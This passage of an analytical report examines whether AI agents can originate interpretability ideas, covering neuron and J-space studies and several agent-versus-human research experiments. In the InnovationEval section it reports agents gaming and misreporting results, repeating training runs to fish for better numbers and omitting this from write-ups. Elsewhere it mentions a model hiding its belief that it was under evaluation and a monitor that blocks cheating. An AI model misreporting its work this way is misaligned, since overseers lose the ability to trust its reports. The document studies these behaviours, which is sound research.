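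That mistake matters for automation because software has described neurons in bulk since 2023, and its poor scores seemed to confirm that neurons were the wrong unit. If Cammarata is right, flawed tools were part of the reason a lot of level 1 work supported a wrong answer to a level 3 question, and a person had to suspect the tools before anyone revisited the question.

### What the agents added

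Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and routes each token to only a few of them. They described three ways neurons could fail as units: neurons might have no identifiable role of their own, they might fire strongly on too wide a mix of inputs, or no description might be precise enough to predict their activity.

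The team first found that most neurons do little at any given moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so a researcher can explain most of what the experts do for a token from roughly the strongest 8% of their activations.

The second result concerns modes. The team traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases in which these connections were similar and called each group a mode. For instance, one neuron that is mainly about Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

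Modes also change the standard for judging a neuron. Earlier researchers mostly asked whether the texts that activate it have a common meaning. Tigges and colleagues treat that as secondary and ask first what the neuron does in the network. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that contributes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

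Research agents did the third part of the Goodfire study, which was to experiment on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model then received a description and tried to use it. Three of the tests worked as follows:

1. In detection, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
2. In simulation, the judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers removed the neuron, put the estimates in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The result was 73% of the most they could have restored.
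3. In input synthesis, a model used the description to write text that would excite the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these to overrate, because random text is rarely about Colorado. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag about 50,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Simulation and input synthesis are more demanding, because a vague description would rarely give the right activation strength at the right word.

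The agents' descriptions are level 1 work and the modes are level 2. Goodfire predicted in an earlier post, *You and Your Research Agent*, that researchers would soon be able to reliably get more interpretability by spending more compute, with agents playing a major role. The neuron study roughly fits that prediction. People decided that neurons deserved another look and chose what would count as success, and the agents made it possible to check that decision on many neurons.

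The agents may also have influenced the choice of unit without proposing one. SAE features were appealing partly because they were clean enough for a person to read. Neurons with offshoots, rare modes and two poles are tedious for people to interpret, but cheap agents can do that work, which makes a messier unit more practical.

### The dispute over neurons

Newsroom America's summary includes three objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata conceded that some readers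 had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because they measure different things. A person could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together produce a particular answer. "Hunch" was a fair description of the language-model claims when Potts and Hilton commented, but it is less fair now that the technical paper is out.

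A later test suggests that the remaining problem is large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same sparsity measure to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone reading one neuron description a second would take 79 hours to read the descriptions of all the neurons the largest model needed for a single token.

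The same study found that Goodfire's figure looks somewhat better than it should, because Goodfire had left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. When the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 8%, or 12% if all the neurons compete on equal terms. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this also happens in Goodfire's model, and planned a separate test of the 90% estimate.

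In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts the results came from. Interpretability is supposed to warn people about behaviour they haven't seen yet, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A person again thought of these sensible tests, although agents could run them cheaply.

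At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reached conclusions closer to Goodfire's. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected neurons using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. A simple search could replace the agent, which suggests that choosing neurons took little conceptual skill once the researchers had decided to use them.

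### Anthropic's J-space

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic began with global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and we become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. People can report what is in the workspace, deliberately hold it in mind and reason with it. The team looked for something with the same functions in Claude, without claiming that Claude has experiences.

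They needed a way to find concepts the model could put into words even if it wasn't about to. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works like this:

1. Take the activation vector h at some layer and position in a text, and work out how a tiny change to it would change the final layer, at that position and every later one. The table of these effects is a matrix called a Jacobian.
2. Average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer.
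3. Multiply h by J, then apply the step the model normally uses to turn its final layer into scores for each possible next token:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own matrix for that last step, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. Suppose moving along one direction raises the score for "orange" by 0.3 in almost any text, and moving along another raises it by 3, but only in one text out of a hundred. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.03, so averaging makes the lens favour the first, which is more like a general readiness to talk about oranges.

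Each vocabulary token thus gets its own direction at each layer. J-space consists of the activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though neither appeared in the output.

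Other experiments tested whether these directions affect Claude's answers. When asked to think of a sport, Claude chose soccer. The researchers then replaced the "soccer" direction with the one for "rugby", and Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. They also split Claude's internal representations of various concepts into the part inside J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among Claude's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

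It is debatable whether this is a level 3 proposal. Gurnee and colleagues note that, if superposition is true, their directions are a subset of the model's features. In that case, they found a new way to pick out existing units. But I think the two are different kinds of unit, because an SAE feature is defined by patterns in the activations, while a J-space direction is defined by what it makes the model more likely to say.

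The proposal also involves level 4 work, because it changes the standard for judging units. Bricken and colleagues wanted features that together account for much of what a layer does. J-space would do badly on that test, since it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The team instead judged it by whether it does what a workspace should do. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published in December, Lindsey describes a wider move at Anthropic from decomposing whole models towards safety work and describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

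The lens can only identify concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Some readings make no sense to the researchers.

### Could an agent have found it?

The ideas behind the lens were already in the literature. The older "logit lens" applies the model's last step directly to earlier layers, and other researchers had averaged Jacobians to study relations such as which instrument a musician plays. An agent asked to improve the logit lens might well have combined the two, much as Claude found its SAE improvement in a 2010 paper.

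But an agent would have needed the right metric to find the Jacobian lens. An obvious way to score a lens is by how well it predicts the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens did worst on this measure of the three they compared. The best was the "tuned lens", which is trained for that purpose and tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer. An agent optimising next-token prediction would therefore have moved away from the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens does much better at recovering known intermediate steps, but someone first had to decide that a lens should reveal them.

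Models did take part in the work, with Claude as the subject of the experiments and language models grading some of the results. People designed one experiment and its dishonesty scale, but a model wrote the training examples, in which Claude, interrupted mid-task, reflects on ethical principles. Training on these examples lowered the dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on tasks without any interruption, and removing the related J-space directions raised it to 0.22.

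Another Anthropic method leaves more of the choice of concepts to the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The first copy can use any concept it can express in text, rather than choosing from a fixed dictionary. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Still, people chose to explain single activations in words and to judge each explanation by how well the second copy could rebuild the activation from it.

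### Who did what

According to the Anthropic paper's unusually clear statement of contributions, Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey thought of both the lens and its connection to conscious access. Gurnee and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the first implementation, and Lindsey and Nicholas Sofroniew proposed experiments linking J-space to workspace theory. People outside the company also influenced the result. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June, when the Anthropic report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

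| | Neurons as units | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | A researcher revisiting his own earlier work | Two researchers, using a theory from neuroscience |
| Experiments | Researchers, with agents testing individual neurons | Researchers, with Claude as the subject |
| Interpretation | Agents described neurons, researchers drew the conclusions | Researchers, with outside comments; models graded some results |
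| Writing | One named author for the essay, five for the paper | Three researchers led the drafting |

The table relies on what researchers chose to report, which may leave out contributions from AI. "Developed the first implementation" would be accurate whether Gurnee and Piotrowski typed the code or supervised an agent that did. Readers of a first-person essay can't tell whether a chatbot suggested one of its arguments. The Goodfire paper names five authors and says agents wrote the descriptions, but this doesn't establish who first thought of grouping a neuron's behaviour into modes. So the evidence for a human origin is strong for the central idea of J-space, good for the return to neurons, and weak for the many smaller ideas.

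### What a documented agent origin would look like

Suppose that an agent, and not Gurnee and Lindsey, had come up with the Jacobian lens. To show this, a laboratory would need to keep four things:

1. The prompts and files the agent had at the start. "Find out why middle layers are hard to read" leaves the idea to the agent. "Find directions for concepts the model could verbalise" gives most of it away.
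2. The full log up to the idea's first appearance, with dates, including every message from a person. A casual remark such as "maybe look at future tokens too" could be the decisive contribution.
3. The alternatives the agent proposed and dropped, along with its reasons.
4. The moment when someone selected the idea, who it was and what results they had seen by then.

Parts of such a record already exist for human work. Dehaene and Naccache used a different typeface for passages about findings that came after their first draft. Gurnee and colleagues explain how they arrived at one of their hypotheses. They had told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its mind, and when they made it claim to have detected one, its most likely guess was "elephant". They noticed that "elephant" was already in J-space while Claude was reading the question, so they suspected that Claude was getting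 its answer from J-space. To test this, they injected "lightning" at that earlier point, and Claude reported lightning.

A log shows the order of events but not what caused them. To test whether a person's remark led to an idea, the laboratory could rerun the agent from the same starting point, with and without the remark. If the idea came up in 12 of 20 runs with the remark and 11 of 20 without it, the remark probably didn't matter. If it came up in 12 runs with the remark and none without, the agent probably depended on the remark. But 20 failures wouldn't prove that the agent couldn't have the idea alone, since an idea that comes up in 10% of runs would be missing from all 20 about 12% of the time.

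A person choosing one proposal from four supplies at most 2 bits of information, compared with about 10 for choosing one from a thousand. These numbers are only a rough guide to how much the person contributed, because a choice among four can be hard and most of a thousand proposals may be obviously bad.

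## Experiments that withhold or replace the human idea

Even a complete log records only what happened. To find out what agents would have done without a human idea, researchers have to remove or replace the idea and compare the results. Nobody appears to have done this in interpretability, but several teams did it in neighbouring areas of AI research during 2026. Their results seem contradictory at first. In some experiments agents did just as well without people's ideas, while in others they fell far short of what people had thought of.

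### Training away ten faults

The largest experiment, which Chen and colleagues reported in August 2026, had agents train faults out of small language models. There were ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each one, four agents first compiled a survey of published methods. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same loop:

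1. Read the survey, search the web, look at what the other agents have tried and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. Train the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Get a score from a separate evaluator and post it for the other agents.

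The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 2% on a third has an ordinary average of 34% and a geometric mean of 17%. They didn't count methods that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

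The agents made progress on all ten faults, and for each one their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they did not know about. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

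### Human ideas as rivals and as seeds

The study's 30 human ideas came from 28 researchers and covered seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their proposals, but the idea had to be their own.

Chen and colleagues first compared the human ideas with the agents' methods. They implemented each idea faithfully, trained the model with it three times and scored the results in the usual way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

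This is less decisive than it sounds, because the people had only one attempt and couldn't see results or revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero. A second attempt can often fix that sort of failure, for instance by training less hard or mixing in some ordinary examples, and the agents got feedback after every run.

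The agents also had far more attempts. They produced roughly 150 scored methods, against about four human ideas per fault. If the two sets were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. Some of that advantage is legitimate, because trying many things is a good way to do research, but some of it comes from picking the luckiest score. For both these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as supporting a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150, so this division would make sense even if the agents' ideas were somewhat worse.

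The human ideas also served as seeds for 30 runs, which did about as well as the 30 unseeded runs. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The abstract suggests that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers".

The body of the paper is more careful, because both groups had read the same survey of human research and differed only in who set the direction. An agent that chooses a direction after reading a summary of everything people have tried on sycophancy is still choosing among human ideas. The experiment found that it chooses about as well as a researcher would.

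A less prominent result comes closer to withholding the ideas themselves. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy experiment with one part of the system missing each time. Without the literature survey, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Without the forum where agents shared results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Taken at face value, the published literature helped much more than one extra idea from a researcher. But each condition was run only once, and the intact system scored 29.4% in one comparison and 23.3% in the other, a difference about as large as the effect of removing the forum. The agents without the survey also still remembered much of the literature from training, so if the survey's effect is real, the experiment may underestimate how much the literature helps.

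### Ninety-eight per cent on one method

The literature strongly shaped the agents' choices. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If the seeded runs drifted towards the same methods, the two groups would have ended up alike regardless of where they started.

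The agents' scores kept improving over a run even though their already narrow range of ideas stayed the same or shrank slightly. So these tasks mostly rewarded refining known ideas, which makes them a poor test of the value of a new concept. An interpretability task would have the same problem if every agent trained a slightly better SAE.

The novelty judge gave the winning sycophancy method from the agents without a novelty requirement a score of 39, close to the human ideas' 36. The two extra agents that had to meet a novelty threshold produced more novel methods (64 on sycophancy), which did at least as well on the benchmarks. The agents therefore seem to have converged on one method more by default than because they couldn't find others.

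### A technique the models had never seen

In InnovationEval, the test that Owen and Bye describe, the research group Epoch AI hid a human idea instead of supplying one. The hidden idea, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), is a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and had to do everything from thinking of a technique to deciding when to stop.

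On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also made training much slower, and comparisons that ignore training time favor methods that take longer per step. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times, the part of Sol's gain that stayed within the rules came to 15%, and most of that seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

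Both models wrote this up as a success. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up omitted its repeats. Chen and colleagues caught their agents doing the same thing in 26 of 1,601 methods, so the behavior isn't limited to one test. Anyone who hopes to count agent-made concepts therefore needs somebody to check each claim, which takes some of the expert time that automation was supposed to save.

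Epoch AI's follow-up tests suggest that lacking the idea only partly explains why the models fell short. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still didn't match the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

So the 15% combines two shortfalls, one from not having the idea and one from failing to make it work. Giving the agent the paper in a second run can separate them. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reaches 60% of SDPO's gain with the paper and 15% without it. Then 45 points of the shortfall come from not having the idea and 40 from failing to make it work. Without the second run, one would attribute all 85 points to not having the idea.

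Using SDPO as the standard also introduces a bias, in the opposite direction from the one in Chen and colleagues' study. SDPO is a published success, and nobody uses as a standard the many other training techniques that people presumably tried around the same time and that didn't work. An average researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have reached 15% either.

### Designing experiments when everything else is fixed

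Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* narrows the agent's job further. It defines research taste as picking good problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but it measures only the last two. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a second agent (Claude Opus 4.8) writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Every model gets the same problem, data, scoring and coding agent.

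The human competitors were much stronger than in Chen and colleagues' study. The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks, and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they started. Most importantly, they could iterate under the same budgets as the models, though without AI help in designing experiments. Each task had three experts on average, and only the best attempt counted. The models' results were averaged over six attempts at each task, so here the selection favoured people.

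Claude Opus 5.5 still reached the same results with less than half the experimental compute. The 95% interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. In the next best-known comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had an estimated advantage of 1.68 times on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but the interval included no advantage.

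This is better evidence than a win over one-shot ideas because it covers a part of research that people often call intuition, and it includes deciding what to conclude from a confusing result. However, the designers chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. The headline measure also depends only on how quickly a model reaches the expert's best score, so it gives no extra credit for exceeding it. A new way of understanding a problem might take a model far past that score without helping it get there any sooner. The separate measure of final results would reflect that, and it has shown no recent acceleration.

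### Unpublished papers, graded by their authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. The researchers chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, that weren't yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model use, money for GPUs and web access. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, which the original authors then reviewed as they would any other submission.

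Both authors clearly rejected the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, understood the questions, and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. One paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark on any criterion, but the marks for quality were 2 and 1 out of 4.

Most of the problems came after the agents had their ideas. They tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented this as a substantive negative result. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never really changed course. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left and had been told to use it. Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems that the authors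 later raised, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question, but neither bias seems likely to have lowered a good paper's score to 1 out of 6. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and saw nearly all of the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores may be out of date. The results still show that an agent can have roughly the right idea and get little from it because it doesn't know what evidence would answer the question.

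When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task in June, it similarly noticed that the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

### Judging evaluations and arguments

METR's November 2026 update went further by testing whether models can set or apply standards themselves. In one task, the nearest thing so far to a level 4 test, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". These two statements are hard to reconcile unless a model can design an evaluation competently and still not produce one that METR wants. That is quite plausible, since much of the skill lies in knowing which evaluation is missing.

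In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the dataset contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater has scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, such as how central its point is to the position, how strong the objection is and how much dead weight it carries. The model reads the position, the critique and a rubric and gives its own seven scores. For reasonably clear critiques, its penalty is:

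loss = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

Each Δ is the difference between the model's score and the rater's. For example, a rater might score a fluent critique that misses the main point at 0.3 overall, 0.2 for centrality and 0.5 for strength. A model that overrates the critique because of its style might give it 0.7 overall and 0.8 for centrality, and match the rater's other scores. The loss would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26.

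The ability to spot such a critique is relevant to interpretability, where much of the debate about units consists of arguments that no experiment has yet settled, such as whether superposition is a fact about networks or only a useful way of describing them. But if this is the task METR used, the standard is one person's judgement, and a model with better judgement than the rater would lose marks where they disagreed. The result is therefore better evidence that models judge arguments differently from people than that they judge them badly.

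METR's researchers expect trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. By contrast, elsewhere in the update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Experiment | Fixed in advance | Left to the agents | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fault, model, benchmarks, training time | Training method | One-shot ideas | Agents ahead; human seeds made no difference |
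| *TasteVal* | Problem, data, scoring, programmer | Experiments and conclusions | Best of about three experts | Best model 2.3 times as efficient |
| InnovationEval | Goal, baseline, compute | Technique and experiments | A published success | 15% of the gain at best; no improvement from the other model |
| Unpublished papers | Research question, budget | Almost everything else | A top conference's standard | Two rejections |
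| METR's evaluation design | The request for an evaluation | The evaluation | Staff judgement | None useful |

The obvious explanation is that agents do well when someone has already defined a score, and badly when they have to invent the idea or the standard themselves. This fits most of the table. It also fits how developers train models, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

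InnovationEval doesn't quite fit, because its agents had a clear score to improve and still got almost nowhere. Part of the difference lies in the human comparison, since beating the best of four untested ideas is much easier than matching a technique that became known because it worked. Epoch AI's agents might have looked quite good against researchers who each had eight hours and no chance to run anything, while Chen and colleagues' agents might have looked a lot worse if they had been compared with the best published method for each fault without being shown it.

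But the tasks probably also need different kinds of search. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent could test an idea in half an hour, and small improvements added up. A new technique may score badly until several details are right, so an agent guided by the score can abandon it too soon. In InnovationEval, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up, even though SDPO was known to work. The agents with the unpublished papers also gave up their most ambitious aims early. Researchers who persist with a new idea after the first bad results usually have some reason, apart from the score, to think it should work.

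New units of analysis tend to score badly on the obvious measures. The Jacobian lens did badly at next-token prediction, and replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions lost some of the model's performance. An agent that drops ideas as soon as they score below the existing method would have dropped both.

A score can therefore replace human judgement about which of several working methods is best, but it helps much less in deciding whether to continue with a method that doesn't work yet. The agents in these experiments seem to lack that second kind of judgement more than they lack ideas. This is partly good news for automation, since persistence may be easier to train or prompt than originality. However, the evidence is thin, because it comes from a handful of runs with models that already have successors. An agent that never gave up would also waste a lot of compute on bad ideas.

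### The missing experiment in interpretability

None of these studies tests units of analysis, but an interpretability study could combine the best parts of each. It would test whether a unit chosen by people helps agents predict what a network will do, and whether the agents could have chosen an equally good one themselves.

The researchers would train a set of new networks that nobody has analysed. Some should be easy to explain in terms of neurons and others should not, so that no single unit wins everywhere. Each network would go to three groups of agents with the same compute, the same time and the same software:

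1. The human-unit group gets a unit that people have proposed, with working code for finding it, and has to explain the network in those terms.
2. The agent-chosen group also has to divide the network into parts, but decides for itself what the parts are. It can use a published unit or invent one.
3. The no-unit group can build any predictor it likes, without dividing the network into parts at all.

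The working code matters because of the InnovationEval results. If agents often fail to make a technique work even with the paper, the human-unit group could lose for reasons unrelated to the unit.

Every agent would hand in a program that makes predictions. A separate team would test it with tasks that it keeps secret until all the agents have finished. One task might replace the network's activations at some layer with those from another text and ask how the next word changes. Another might train the network on a hundred new examples and ask which other behaviours will shift. The tasks shouldn't mention neurons, attention heads or features, since a question about removing a head favours whoever divided the network into heads. The score could be the share of error that the program removes compared with a simple guess:

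score = 1 − (program's error / error of a simple guess)

Some invented average scores show how to read the result.

| Human unit | Agent-chosen unit | No unit | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Units help, and agents choose them as well as people do |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | The human unit adds something agents can't yet supply |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Agents choose better units than this human one |
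| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | These tasks don't depend on the unit |

Without the no-unit group, equal scores for the other two groups would look like a success for the agents even if the choice of unit made no difference. If the no-unit group did best, that would be awkward for interpretability but would not discredit it, because people also want explanations to help them understand a network as well as predict it.

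Even the result in the first row would need checking, because the agents in the second group might all have matched people by choosing SAE features, which people invented. The best way to avoid this is to use a human unit that hasn't been published. Researchers who are about to propose a new unit could share it with the experimenters first, as the two groups of NeurIPS authors shared their questions. The agents would still know every older unit, so the difference between the first two groups would estimate how much one more human concept helps.

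The researchers should lend the unit before they know how well it works. Otherwise the agents would be competing with something already known to work well, as they were with SDPO. The people should also see some early results and be able to revise their proposal, unlike the 28 researchers in Chen and colleagues' study. The comparison should use the average of all runs in each group, not the best run.

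How many runs would this take? To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, an experiment with separate networks for each group needs about 141 runs per group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (⅓)² ≈ 141

Giving all three groups the same networks reduces the number of networks needed, because the harder networks are then harder for every group. If scores on the same network have a correlation of 0.6, the number falls to 141 × (1 − 0.6), or about 57 networks, which at three runs per network makes 171 runs. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, 171 runs of 48 hours each would cost about $33,000 in model fees. At the $3,000 per run allowed for the unpublished papers, they would cost about $513,000. GPU time would be extra, but a large laboratory could easily afford the total.

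Finding enough human units would be harder, because new kinds of unit don't appear often and researchers who have one may not want to delay publication. Fifty-seven runs with a single unit provide evidence about that unit but very little about human ideas in general. Testing five units on a dozen networks each would be more informative, though the result for each unit would be less precise.

A small addition to the experiment would test whether agents give up too early. In half of the runs in the agent-chosen group, agents would have to use at least a third of their compute on the first new unit they propose before dropping it. If their scores rose, the problem would be a lack of persistence, which better instructions might fix. Lower scores would mean the agents were probably right to drop those units.

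People would still have decided that predicting a network's behaviour is the right test, so the experiment couldn't reach level 4. It could go further if agents wrote the prediction tasks in some of the runs. The researchers would record which units do best on the agents' tasks and which do best on the human team's. When later versions of the same networks show a fault that nobody foresaw, the researchers could check which set of tasks had favoured the units that would have given some warning.

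## What laboratories report about who chooses research directions

Controlled experiments have so far covered a few tasks for a few days at a time. Researchers at AI companies use agents all year, on projects they care about, and the companies increasingly publish information about how this changes their work. Most of the numbers they publish concern execution, such as how much code agents write and how many experiments researchers run, and only a few concern who decides what to study.

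### Thresholds that leave out the ideas

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The October 2024 version covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Neither condition depends on who has the ideas, since entry-level researchers mostly carry out projects that somebody else has chosen, and a company can make faster progress without its models choosing any.

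By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. Hjalmar Wijk, first author on the RE-Bench paper, noted this in comments on the model's system card (the safety document published with a release). The user wunan reposted his comments on the forum LessWrong. Heavy users of the model estimated that it sped them up by a median factor of 2, which Wijk suspected was inflated.

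Once a model passes nearly every test, the tests can't show how much more it could do, so surveys and other internal evidence matter more, though outsiders find this evidence hard to judge. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

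In its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its tests had begun to saturate. The factor of two matters because the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy uses it to define a threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic would meet that threshold if capabilities improved twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explained the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A company could cross either threshold while people still chose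 every research project.

### Eight times the code

In June 2026 Anthropic published a fuller account, *When AI builds itself*. Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a standard test where Claude must make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

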